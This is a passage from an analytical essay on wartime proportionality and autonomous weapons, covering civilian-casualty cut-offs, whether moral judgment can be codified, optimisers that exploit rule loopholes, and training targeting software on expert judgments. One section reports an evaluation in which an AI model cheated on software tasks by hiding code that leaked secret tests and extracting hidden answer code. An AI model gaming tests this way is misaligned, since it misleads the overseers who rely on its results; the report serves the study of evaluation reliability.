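Whether those five lives count depends on how far beyond the strike the army may look, which is a version of the old dispute about "concrete and direct" advantage. Other gains are even harder to express in lives. A country that surrendered on the first day of an invasion might lose fewer people than one that fought, but few would conclude that an army gains nothing by stopping an invader. Soldiers fight partly for territory and independence, which the number of deaths prevented does not measure.

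Even with a common unit, an army would also have to choose a threshold. Winter takes proportionality to require that the gain outweigh the harm. The Protocol's test is whether the harm is excessive in relation to the gain, which could mean a higher or a lower limit. An army could set the limit at one civilian death for each life saved, close to Hurka's exchange rate for soldiers and civilians, but it would have to defend that choice on moral grounds. It would also need an exchange rate between deaths and injuries. Winter asks how one death compares with preventing a dozen serious injuries, and turns for guidance to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. Bentham listed features that make a pleasure or pain matter more, such as its intensity, its duration and the number of people it affects. Programmers could use his list to decide what to measure, but they would still have to decide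 how much weight to give each item.

### Limits that ignore the gain

A limit on civilian casualties alone leaves out the military advantage they are supposed to be weighed against. Suppose an army programs its munitions to reject any strike expected to kill more than five civilians. A munition could then kill four civilians to destroy an empty supply truck, but could not kill six to stop a missile launcher that was about to hit a crowded town. Raising the limit to ten would allow the strike on the launcher, but it would also allow up to ten civilian deaths to destroy the truck.

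An army could set separate limits for different targets, as the Americans did for bin Laden and for low-level commanders. This takes military gain into account, much as the levels of military necessity do in Arkin's governor. But it works only to the extent that targets of the same type have the same value. The radar beside the apartment block is worth much more an hour before the raid than an hour after it, yet a fixed limit for radars would allow the same number of deaths at both times.

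Casualty limits also miss damage to civilian objects, which the Protocol counts, so wrecking a city's waterworks at night could be disproportionate even if nobody was inside. And a limit on the average number of deaths can hide the risk of a much higher toll. A strike with a 10 percent chance of killing 40 people, and otherwise killing nobody, has an expected toll of four. It passes a limit of five, as does a strike that is certain to kill four. An army could add a second limit on the worst likely result, but it would have to choose that number as well.

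A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike also doesn't cap the total. If an army carries out 200 strikes that are each expected to kill four civilians, every strike is within a limit of five, but together they are expected to kill 800.

A limit on the ratio of advantage to harm still lets total expected deaths grow without end, but only if the claimed advantage grows with them. If every strike must bring at least 10 points of advantage for each expected death, then 200 strikes expected to kill 800 people must bring at least 8,000 points in total. This protection depends on adding up the gains accurately. If the enemy replaces each radar within a week, 200 strikes may each have gained something at the time and still leave its air defences as strong as before.

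The law doesn't cap the total either, because it assesses attacks rather than whole wars. A campaign that kills 800 civilians may consist entirely of lawful strikes. But several states want to measure advantage over an attack as a whole, and Winter thinks they should then measure harm just as broadly, including long-term effects on civilians' physical and mental health. He cites another legal scholar, R. J. Barber, who sees a "logical inconsistency" in viewing the advantage broadly and the suffering narrowly. On this view, a program that credited each strike with its contribution to a campaign would have to weigh the campaign's total civilian harm against its total gain.

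Per-strike limits also give planners a reason to divide attacks. An attack on three buildings that would kill 12 civilians exceeds a limit of five, but three separate strikes that would kill four each are all allowed. With autonomous weapons, this could happen without anyone intending it. If a commander releases 50 munitions over a city, each with a limit of five, her orders allow up to 250 expected deaths. Munitions without a radio link could not receive data on how many people the others had already killed.

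She could instead give all 50 munitions a shared allowance of, say, 20 deaths. This would cap the total, but the munitions would have to communicate constantly, and the first ones to find targets might use up the allowance on trucks before another found the radar. To prevent that, someone would have to decide how many deaths to reserve for better targets, which again means comparing lives with military gains.

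### From a ceiling to a permission

Gersten's account of how the American numbers began is a reason not to see them purely as restraints. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house with four people. Gersten, who then ran the Predator operations cell, told Defense Daily that a military lawyer in Florida forbade the shot because nobody could prove who the four were. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and US forces lost him.

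According to Gersten, the regional command held a conference some months later to set numbers in advance, mainly for use against lawyers and others who questioned commanders. He said a general could then say, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in," and the lawyer would have to stand down.

The lawyer had asked whether the four people were civilians. With a cut-off of six, the answer would not have affected the general's authority to fire, because four civilians would have been within the limit. The answer still mattered under the law, both for the duty to verify targets and for weighing the harm. If Gersten's account is right, the number was useful to commanders partly because it ended a discussion that the law requires.

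Gersten is one officer recalling events from some twenty years earlier, and he is openly impatient with lawyers. He is also critical of the NCV, which he thinks ignored the confusion and speed of war. When he needed to exceed the number, he recalls, he would wake General Lloyd Austin, then head of the regional command, to ask for a value of 15, and Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. Gersten may have called only about strong cases. But if Austin always gave the same answer, requiring his approval added little scrutiny and left the judgment with Gersten.

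Other people interviewed by Defense Daily thought the numbers had protected civilians. Chris Woods, director of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm from air strikes, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes, and that higher ones gave commanders more latitude. The article does not give that evidence. PBS reported that drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen became much less frequent after the US government required near certainty that they would harm no civilians. This is consistent with Woods's view, though other things may also have reduced the number of strikes.

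These accounts are compatible, because a low number can prevent strikes that a commander would otherwise have ordered, while a high one can encourage a commander to stop thinking once the estimate falls below it. This danger is greater in a weapon than in a headquarters. If the limit is six and the estimate is four, an officer can still decide that the target isn't worth four lives, but a munition that treats the limit as its whole test of proportionality will strike.

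An engineer can avoid this by using the number only as a veto. A strike below the cut-off would still have to pass a separate proportionality test. The cut-off would be a useful safeguard, but the definition of "excessive" would be left to the other test.

### Weighing lives before the war

Winter nevertheless wants people to settle the numbers, and thinks autonomous weapons make this unavoidable. He expects machines to be unable to make real judgments for decades, so they can only apply judgments that people have already made. This forecast is weak evidence now, since he published it in 2018 and relied on a survey of AI experts. His proposal does not depend on it, though, because an army might prefer machines to apply values it had chosen itself even if they could judge.

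The first step would be to work out which gains and harms matter in war and how to weigh them. Policy makers, military officials and programmers would then turn the result into algorithms. Winter also wants lawyers and ethicists to help choose the values, and does not try to specify the algorithms himself. He contrasts this with the rules for self-driving cars proposed by a German government commission. Those rules allow programming that reduces the number of people injured in an unavoidable crash, but hand control back to the driver when the choice is between one life and another. A weapon may be unable to hand control to a person if the enemy is jamming its signals or there is too little time.

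One argument for settling the numbers beforehand is consistency. At present, people may die in a strike that another officer would have refused. If every munition used the same weights, the outcome would not depend on which officer was on duty. Winter adds that officers decide in confusion and sometimes in personal danger, whereas a peacetime committee could take its time and work in safety.

Numbers also make decisions easier to review. An investigator could compare the estimate with the limit in force and see whether anyone had overridden that limit. Reviewers could also look for trends. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three general-purpose language models choose actions in 90 simulated conflicts and used a simulated casualty value to measure how much civilian harm they tolerated. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.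 Both averages are below the cut-off of 30 that the Americans used in Iraq, so someone checking only whether the average exceeded that limit would have missed the increase. Reviewers could not tell from the score whether the later targets were more valuable, so the increase could prompt an investigation but could not settle whether the added harm was excessive.

The third benefit is that the public can debate a number. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without an NCV, or something like it, nothing forces the military to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. A voter or a foreign government can object to the number 30 more easily than to the word "excessive". Winter hopes that publishing NCVs would encourage states to give more weight to civilian harm than the law requires. States could also agree on common NCVs, in peacetime or with their enemy at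 the start of a war. Winter thinks such agreements may be easier to reach than a ban on autonomous weapons.

Stricter limits would also help with disagreement about where excessive harm begins. The three officers would accept at most three, five and eight deaths to destroy the radar, so all of them would accept a strike expected to kill three. An army that set its limit at three could stay below the boundary without knowing exactly where it is, though it would have to give up some lawful strikes.

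A strict limit on civilian deaths may itself lead to civilian deaths. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Defense Daily that the zero limit against Islamic State prolonged the war and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. He offered no figures, and a government would need some before relying on his argument. He also described a way to reduce the military disadvantage of restraint. When Iraqi forces put anti-aircraft missiles next to mosques, he had his aircraft attack them with 500-pound bombs filled with concrete instead of explosives. A strict limit gives planners a reason to look for such weapons.

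A casualty limit that is safe for one target may be far too high for another. Three deaths might be acceptable for the radar before the raid, while none would be for an empty truck. A single limit that was safe for every target would therefore have to be zero or close to it. To allow more, an army would need different limits for different targets and situations, and the officers would have to agree on each one.

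Publishing the limit would also create problems. An enemy could keep four civilians beside every radar if it learned that a munition would not strike when expected civilian deaths exceeded three. The commander could change the limit or keep it secret, but either would make it harder for the public to hold the army to the limit.

Bentham did not expect anyone to apply his method with mathematical precision to every judgment. Winter replies that Bentham lived long before computers and that technology now makes such precision possible. Computers would help an army add up the harm from hundreds of strikes, but someone would first have to decide how much each death, injury and destroyed radar should count.

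## Could any finite set of rules be enough?

Winter wants policy makers and programmers to settle the numbers. Some philosophers believe that however many rules they then added, the rules would still sometimes give the wrong answer. These philosophers think moral judgment is not codifiable, meaning that nobody can state it completely in a finite set of rules that work without further judgment. In 2015 the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser used this claim to argue against autonomous weapons.

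### What a kind person knows

The claim goes back to John McDowell, who drew it from Aristotle. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he starts with a kind person, someone who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. Such a person can't simply spare people's feelings, but also has to see when another person's rights matter more and fairness comes first.

McDowell finds it implausible, for "any reasonably adult moral outlook", that this knowledge consists of general principles which, together with the facts, determine each decision. However carefully people wrote down what they thought morality required, they would sooner or later meet a case where applying the code mechanically struck them as wrong. They need not have changed their minds, because the code might never have captured quite what they thought.

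McDowell doesn't think ranking the principles would help, because nobody could rank them in advance for every situation. A woman who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend need not believe that friends always come before parties. She acts well because her friend's trouble stands out to her as what matters that evening.

A sceptic may ask what makes such a judgment correct if no formula supports it. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 reaches 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and insists he is going on as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 is consistent with this. McDowell concludes that even arithmetic depends on people sharing a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. A judgment can therefore be rational even if nobody can derive it from a formula.

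This doesn't show that machines can't follow rules, since a pocket calculator can continue past 1000 correctly. The case against a rulebook depends on the claim that exceptions would always turn up. McDowell doesn't prove this claim, and relies on readers to find the alternative implausible.

Jonathan Dancy gives a reason to expect exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he holds that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case need not do so in every other. The encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism* illustrates this with colours. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Reasons for action can reverse too. An act's illegality usually counts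 against it, but can count in its favour for someone protesting against that law.

Philosophers call Dancy's position moral particularism. Its boldest form is the view that there are no defensible moral principles. A more cautious version, which Dancy has also defended, is only the claim that moral thought does not depend on having such principles.

### The argument against autonomous weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser appeal to both McDowell and Dancy. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) sets out their argument in three steps:

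1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

Just war theory adds that those who fight should be able to respond to moral reasons, which gives armies a reason not to use such weapons. To apply the argument to proportionality, one must also assume that deciding whether harm is excessive takes moral judgment. People who hold the judgment-based account already accept this. (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also have a separate objection, about machines that act correctly but not for the right reasons.)

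The blog's author doubts both premises. The claim that a weapon needs a codified morality overlooks systems that learn from examples without anyone stating the principles. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser admit they could be wrong about whether morality can be codified and about machines, but say that if they are right, their argument holds for every future machine. The blog's author agrees that it would, but considers both claims too uncertain to persuade everyone to reject the weapons.

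The conclusion also doesn't rule out that a weapon that exercises no judgment could make the right decision almost every time, if situations that the rules handle badly are rare.

### Adding facts to the radar case

In the numerical version of the radar case, a strike at the kerb was expected to kill four residents and still passed the proportionality test with a minimum ratio of 10.

Suppose the attacking army has told civilians to leave the district. Residents usually obey such orders, so the drafters have written a rule that lowers the estimate of civilian deaths by three quarters when one has been given, in this case from four to one. But this time the enemy has responded by locking the residents in the building and bringing in more families from the next street. The order is now a reason to expect more people in the building, which is the kind of reversal Dancy describes.

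Suppose instead that a ceasefire is due in an hour. If the commander has cancelled the raid because of it, destroying the radar gains almost nothing. If the enemy plans to use the last hour to shoot down an aircraft full of soldiers, destroying the radar may gain more than usual. The strike might also wreck the ceasefire. If the strike made a collapse 10 percentage points more likely, and further fighting would kill 200 civilians, it would cause another 20 expected deaths (200 × 0.1). Lawyers could argue about whether those deaths count as incidental harm from this attack. The drafters would have to settle that question before they knew anything about the ceasefire.

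Programmers could add rules for blocked evacuations and for ceasefires. They would then need an exception for a ceasefire that the enemy had already broken three times, and perhaps another for cases where the enemy commander had just promised to keep it. If McDowell is right, no finite list of such rules and exceptions would cover every case.

But most of these facts affect either how many civilians will die or what the army will gain, and Article 51 already requires attackers to consider both. The failure was in the drafters' shortcut for estimating how many residents had left. The examples are better evidence against a detailed rulebook than against the general principle it is meant to apply.

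The radar crew who stop to rescue residents from a burning flat are a harder case. If killing the crew would leave the residents to die, a program could count those deaths as harm. But some officers would hold fire even if firefighters had arrived and the residents no longer needed the crew, because they think it wrong to kill people during a rescue. That reason concerns neither civilian harm nor military advantage. Someone who holds the legal-rule account can say it is a matter of mercy rather than proportionality.

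### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have a version of the problem that does not depend on any theory of virtue. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. In a passage quoted in Harvard's *Legal Theory*, he says the rule plainly covers a car but asks whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He concludes that general words must have "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases".

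"Excessive" also has a settled core of clear cases, such as bombarding a village because of a single sniper. The radar at the kerb is in the penumbra if competent officers disagree about whether attacking it would be excessive. The drafters would not have to resolve such cases if the munition held fire in all of them, as Haque's standard for doubtful attacks would require.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, argued that a rule's wording doesn't reliably settle even the core cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes his position as the view that a rule's language alone can never determine a legal outcome. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) recounts Fuller's example of a military truck from the Second World War set on a pedestal as a memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, but someone who wanted a quiet, safe park would have no reason to ban this one.

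A munition could face a similar problem if a museum displayed an old radar vehicle outside, with its transmitter running to show visitors how it worked. The vehicle would match the target profile perfectly. An instruction to hold fire in doubtful cases would not help, because nothing in the sensor readings would make this case look doubtful.

Hart accepted that judges must rely on sensible considerations when the rules do not settle a case. According to course notes from Pomona College, his critics replied that those considerations must be part of the law. If they are right, the law of proportionality contains more than its written rules. It need not on Hart's view, but someone still has to decide the cases those rules leave open.

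### Finite principles and the skill to apply them

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept that reasons can reverse, but think they do so in regular ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their argument, people with practical wisdom can reliably judge a full range of new situations, which would be impossible if morality had no pattern. McKeever and Ridge infer that only a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and that a finite number of circumstances can enable or defeat them. For example, "an evacuation order is evidence that residents have left, unless someone has stopped them from leaving" is still a rule, with a condition added.

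Mark Schroeder replies that people often gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles, and that McKeever and Ridge assume more practical wisdom than people need to have. Others think moral skill can fail in completely new circumstances, in which case the commander might do no better than the rules.

Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, their principles might not help a programmer. Philosophers distinguish principles that explain what makes an act right from principles that people can use to decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market, but an investor who knew nothing else would not know what to buy. Similarly, an officer may need skill to see that a locked door defeats the usual inference from an evacuation order. McKeever and Ridge's argument does not remove the need for that skill, and a machine would not gain the skill just by having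 the principle written into it.

Chappell argues in *Virtues and rules* that even particularists are committed to rules. If the rescue gives one officer a reason to hold fire, it gives the same reason to any similar officer in exactly the same circumstances, and that is a rule. The disagreement is then only about how detailed the rules are. That detail matters to an engineer, because a rule that applies only to this building, this crew and this fire is no use at the next building.

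Chappell also thinks some rules have no exceptions, since the fact that an act would be torturing babies never counts in its favour. This suggests that absolute prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking civilians, are easier to write down than a test that compares harm with gain, though an engineer would still need to identify the civilians.

### Rules that are sometimes wrong

McDowell was writing about a whole conception of how to live, and a law can be much simpler. A speed limit, for example, can be complete even if nobody could codify good driving. States could likewise agree on a fixed table of permitted civilian harm, and a weapon that followed the table would comply with that law.

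The states that adopted *Additional Protocol I* chose the word "excessive" instead of a table. An engineer who writes a simpler rule replaces their test with another, which is lawful only if every strike the new rule allows would also pass the original test. The possibility of a codifiable law therefore suggests that states could change the law, but it does not show that anyone has codified the present one.

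A state might adopt a rule it knows will be wrong in some cases, because the people who would otherwise decide are wrong more often. Frederick Schauer is a leading defender of this reasoning. A commander may be frightened or want revenge, and a general free to weigh each case may use that freedom to excuse whatever he already wanted to do.

Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical soldier who chooses morally inappropriate targets 20 percent of the time with a hypothetical machine that does so 5 percent of the time. If those figures were real, few people would insist on using the soldier merely because he exercised judgment.

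Anyone making this defence accepts that the machine will choose some targets wrongly, and that its designers may know beforehand in what kinds of cases. The defence also depends on error rates. To measure them for proportionality, reviewers would have to decide which strikes were excessive, and they could not use the machine's own rules to decide that without assuming the rules were right.

Encoded constraints still leave commanders some discretion they might abuse. Suppose a test requires a target to be worth at least 10 points for each death. If a strike at the kerb would kill seven residents, a radar worth 60 points fails, but a commander who wants the strike can score the radar at 70 so that it passes.

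### MacIntosh's case for automation

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) goes further, arguing that the values behind the rule of law require automating it as much as possible. The rule of law is supposed to let people live under impartial principles, but human officials are biased, weak-willed and easily exhausted. Programmers have the same failings, but they can work without time pressure, and colleagues, judges and interest groups can check the result.

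MacIntosh imagines a government that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that side's fighters would take revenge for old religious conflicts. Instead of arming them, the government could send autonomous weapons it programmed itself, which might spare more lives and lead to a more lasting peace.

He recognises that this argument may assume too simple a view of law. Law is the literal application of unambiguous rules on what he calls the rote conception, and a continuing argument about inherently ambiguous rules on the deliberation conception. He thinks machines could produce acceptable law even on the deliberation conception. A machine judge might pick at random one of the interpretations the parties proposed, then search past cases for statements that supported it. If it found none, it would try another interpretation. In his view, the law often allows several answers and "good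 enough is all that law ever is", so people who did not know about the random choice might find the verdict plausible.

For armies, he imagines a program called "WebGeneral". Platoon leaders would enter the risk to soldiers, the risk to civilians and the importance of the target, and the program would authorise missions that respected distinction, necessity and proportionality. He thinks it would be easier to build than a robot soldier, which would have to recognise objects in the real world.

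The random choice fits badly with the impartiality that MacIntosh values. Two munitions could find identical radars beside identical buildings, and only one might strike. He judges a crude legal standard by whether "we" would be comfortable operating under it, but the residents of the apartment block would have no part in choosing it. WebGeneral would also depend on the platoon leader to say how important the target was, so a person would still make much of the judgment.

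MacIntosh comes close to McDowell when he concedes that understanding law includes knowing that people should sometimes break it, and doubts that another law always determines when. A robot that obeyed blindly would therefore not fully understand law. To take full part in law, a machine would also have to take part in morality. Unlike Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, MacIntosh thinks sufficiently sophisticated machines might be able to do so.

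### Passing the test and defeating its purpose

Even when everyone agrees on a rule's purpose, a system may satisfy the rule's wording in a way that defeats that purpose. This engineering problem would arise even if morality could be fully codified. It is most likely when software searches many options for the one with the highest score.

Suppose programmers program a munition to maximise military advantage while keeping expected civilian deaths at or below five. It can strike the radar vehicle now, at the kerb, for 60 points of advantage and five expected deaths, or wait until the vehicle drives into a field, for 59 points and no expected deaths. The program strikes now, because deaths within the limit do not affect its score. The programmers set the limit to protect civilians, but the program will accept up to five expected deaths for even a slight gain in advantage.

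The programmers could instead subtract 10 points for each expected death. Striking now would score 60 − 50 = 10 and waiting would score 59, so the munition would wait. But they would have to decide how many points to subtract for each death, which requires the comparison between lives and military gain that a simple limit let them avoid.

An optimiser can also exploit errors in the estimate of harm. The casualty factor in the US method drops sharply halfway out from the target, so moving the aim point a few feet could cut the estimate for the apartment block from 12 casualties to 3 while hardly changing the real danger. An analyst might never notice this, but a program that compared thousands of aim points would tend to choose those where the method underestimates the harm, even if nobody intended to deceive. Subtracting points for each death would not prevent this, because the program would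 use the wrong number of deaths.

Engineers can repair each of these faults once they find it, without first resolving a moral disagreement. For instance, they could make the casualty factor fall gradually with distance. But it is difficult to find the faults before the optimiser exploits them.

Recent AI systems other than weapons have found many such faults. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret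 tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

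METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR could not tell how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was from its passes alone, because it also needed to know how the model had passed. An army testing targeting software would have a similar problem if it counted only the strikes that stayed within the harm limit. The comparison is limited because GPT-5.6 Sol could write and run code, whereas a munition that checks one proposed strike against a fixed formula has little opportunity to look for loopholes. Planning software that searches freely among targets, weapons, aim points and times would have much more opportunity.

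## Can a system learn the judgment from human decisions instead?

Most people can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone, but few could write down rules for doing it. Engineers got computers to recognise speech largely by training them on recordings labelled with the correct words, and an army could try the same with proportionality. Its engineers would collect descriptions of possible attacks, each labelled with whether somebody judged the harm excessive. A program would predict each label and adjust its internal numbers slightly whenever it was wrong. After enough rounds it could predict labels for attacks it had never seen, even though nobody had specified what makes harm excessive and it might be impossible to work that out from the program's numbers.

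Learning from human decisions avoids part of the argument that moral judgment is not codifiable, because a program might copy people who judge well without written principles. A strict follower of McDowell could reply that a trained program is also a finite set of instructions and will eventually get a case wrong. But people also learn from a finite number of examples, so the practical issue is how well the program handles new cases.

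A trained program can repeat the mistake made by the drafters of the rulebook. If all its training cases come from districts where an evacuation order emptied the buildings, it will probably learn that an order makes a strike more acceptable, and apply that even when the enemy has locked the residents in. The drafters could find the faulty rule and rewrite it. To correct the program, engineers would have to notice the failure, collect cases in which residents were locked in, and train it again.

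### A command for every case

The law professors Casey and Niblett (2015) expect prediction to make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, they imagine lawmakers setting a complex goal, which machines translate into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios", each called a micro-directive. For example, a legislature might decide to keep road deaths below a certain number, and each driver would then see a speed limit calculated for the road, hour and weather. The limit would be as definite as a rule, but it would drop in thick fog, as a sensible driver's speed would.

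In the radar case, a micro-directive might bar the munition from striking at the kerb until the residents leave for work, or limit it to the smaller warhead, so nobody in the field would have to interpret "excessive".

*The Death of Law* (Endicott and Yeung, 2021) examines the case for replacing general legal rules with norms computed for particular people, and what this would mean for the rule of law. In war, one drawback is that a soldier would have no way to check a command that a computer had worked out a second earlier for a particular street. He can learn a general rule, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, before a battle and recognise an order that breaks it.

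The speed-limit example also depends on a measurable goal. If the government wants fewer than 1,000 road deaths a year, it can count the deaths and lower the limits if there are too many. An army can also count the dead after its strikes, but it can't determine from the count alone whether the deaths were excessive for what it gained. To produce micro-directives for proportionality, the machine would therefore have to predict what people would judge excessive, and its commands would be only as good as those judgments.

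### What the examples would have to contain

Each training case would have to describe the attack as the commander saw it beforehand, including the expected harm, the military plan and any safer alternatives. The person labelling it would have to ignore what happened next, as the law requires of investigators. In *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, Broude and Levy (2019) ran an experiment on how well laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience can do this.

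An officer approved the 2017 strike in Mosul without knowing that civilians were in the building. If a labeller marks the strike as excessive because of the civilian deaths, but the program is given only what the officer knew, it will learn that two snipers in an apparently empty building are a reason to hold fire. If the labeller adds the civilians to the description, the program will learn a sensible lesson, but about a different case from the one the officer faced.

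Armies have records of real decisions, but a commander may hold fire without judging that the harm would be excessive. She may be short of missiles, or the expected deaths may exceed a cut-off that her government set for political reasons. A program trained on American records from Iraq in 2003 and from Afghanistan in 2009, where the cut-off was far lower, might learn to give Afghan civilians more weight than Iraqi ones. The records would also have to include proposed strikes that staff rejected early on, because otherwise they would contain few examples of clearly excessive harm.

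Official findings are scarce and hard to turn into labels. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft launched two guided bombs at a railway bridge in Serbia. Both hit a passenger train that was crossing, killing at least ten people. According to the report on NATO's campaign published by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the reviewing committee accepted that the bridge was a lawful target and saw no basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether launching the second had been reckless, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. Someone building a data set could record this as an acceptable strike, even though the committee had decided only that it did not warrant a criminal investigation.

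An army could commission judgments instead. The Israeli jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer proposes mock trials on a range of situations, because so few real rulings exist to guide commanders. He also wants experienced commanders, prosecutors, public defenders and judges to sit with the policymakers. Such trials could produce the labelled cases that engineers need, along with reasons, but they would help only if the participants agreed often enough for a program to learn from their judgments.

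### How many deaths for a headquarters?

The best evidence of how far experts agree is an experiment reported in *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), in the European Journal of International Law. Three of the researchers had described it in detail in Hebrew the year before, in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), which appeared with a reply by Kremnitzer.

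The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 Americans who were neither. Each read about two attacks in a war, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small airbase. In both descriptions, the army had no less deadly way to gain the same advantage, so participants did not have to consider using a smaller bomb or attacking at a better time.

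Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then chose one of four answers. They could permit the attack only if it put no civilian lives at risk, permit it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, name the highest number of civilian deaths they would allow, or say they could not give a reasoned answer. The researchers asked them to ignore injuries and damage to buildings.

Because nobody knows the correct number, the researchers looked for three signs of reliable judgment. Experts should roughly agree, allow more deaths for a more valuable target, and not change their answers because of irrelevant details. To test the third, the researchers varied the order of the two attacks and whether each had already happened. They also told some participants that the attack would kill 30 people, to see whether this figure influenced their answers.

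The experts did well on the general idea of proportionality. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the laypeople, whose choices were spread fairly evenly over the three substantive answers. Academics and officers also tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, while laypeople did not do so consistently. The figure of 30 influenced academics and laypeople, and the order of the attacks influenced academics. The researchers found no significant effect of either on the officers.

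But the experts' numbers were very far apart:

| Group and target | Median | Gap between 25th and 75th percentiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics, headquarters | 125 | 450 | 2,027 |
| Officers, headquarters | 50 | 183 | 11,448 |
| Laypeople, headquarters | 47.5 | 90 | 53,393 |
| Academics, airbase | 50 | 85 | 527 |
| Officers, airbase | 50 | 80 | 30,888 |
| Laypeople, airbase | 40 | 88 | 90,259 |

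The averages are so much higher than the medians because a few people gave very large numbers. Even without them, the middle half of the academics' answers ranged from 50 to 500 deaths for the same headquarters. Lawyers and philosophers did not differ much from each other, and neither did officers with and without combat experience.

Nationality made more difference. American academics and officers gave higher medians than non-American ones and agreed less among themselves. As a rough test of agreement, Statman and colleagues divided the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles by the median and looked for a ratio of 1 or less. No national group met that threshold. The non-American academics came closest, with a ratio of 1.15 for the headquarters, while the American officers had a ratio of 5.43 for the same target.

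The researchers conclude that the principle does not reliably protect civilians, even when both sides try to follow it. They add that experts who disagree this much cannot reliably review past attacks, so courts would rarely be justified in convicting a soldier for disproportionate harm. They don't want to abolish the principle, because experts agree about extreme cases, and they suggest that the treaty's drafters may have had only such cases in mind.

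Some of the spread in participants' answers probably comes from the task they were given. Kremnitzer attributes part of the spread to the vagueness of the rule and part to conflicting moral views, but also thinks participants may have valued the targets differently. A real military staff would know which headquarters it was attacking and what the enemy would lose.

Naming a maximum number of deaths is also harder than approving or refusing one strike. At least three quarters of the academics who gave a number for the headquarters set limits of 50 or more, so they would have approved a strike expected to kill 20 people. They would have split more evenly over strikes with expected deaths near the middle of their answers. The 40th and 60th percentiles were 100 deaths apart, according to the summary in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*, and between four and six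 in ten of the academics would have approved a strike with an expected death toll in that range.

An engineer who trained a program on these numbers would have to choose how it measures error, which looks like a purely technical choice. Many programs learn by minimising the square of their errors, which pushes their predictions towards the average answer. Others minimise the absolute size of their errors, which pushes their predictions towards the median. Trained on the officers' answers about the headquarters, the first kind of program would learn a limit of about 11,400 civilian deaths, and the second would learn a limit of 50. Any engineer would notice the larger figure and probably discard the highest answers, but she would then be deciding which officers' judgment the weapon should copy.

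### Who the teachers are

The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 campaign and proposed the reasonable-commander test thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative value to military advantage and harm to civilians. Its ICTY report also lists questions that people have to settle before weighing the two, such as which harms and gains to include, over what time and area, and how much danger a commander must accept for her own troops. Two officers could answer all of these questions differently and still both label a strike acceptable, so a program trained only on the labels would not learn what they disagreed about.

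One might guess from the committee's remark that an army could make its software more cautious by hiring academics as labellers. The experiment gives no support for this, since the academics' median for the headquarters was two and a half times the officers'. (Experts on the law and ethics of war are not all human rights lawyers, of course.)

Labellers' politics may matter more than their profession. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, asked 331 practising lawyers and legal academics to judge a military plan for killing a suspected terrorist. The plan had 16 versions, combining four levels of importance with four levels of harm to people's rights. As the law requires, the experts rated the plan as more proportionate when its goal was more important and when it infringed rights less. But the average probability of calling the plan proportionate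 was 90.9 percent for hawks, 78.1 percent for centrists and 52.1 percent for doves, even excluding people at the two political extremes.

The researchers found no sign that hawks and doves responded to the facts differently. The two groups seem to have started with different limits on acceptable harm and then adjusted them in similar ways. A program could therefore learn from either group that a more important target justifies more harm, but learn a different limit from each.

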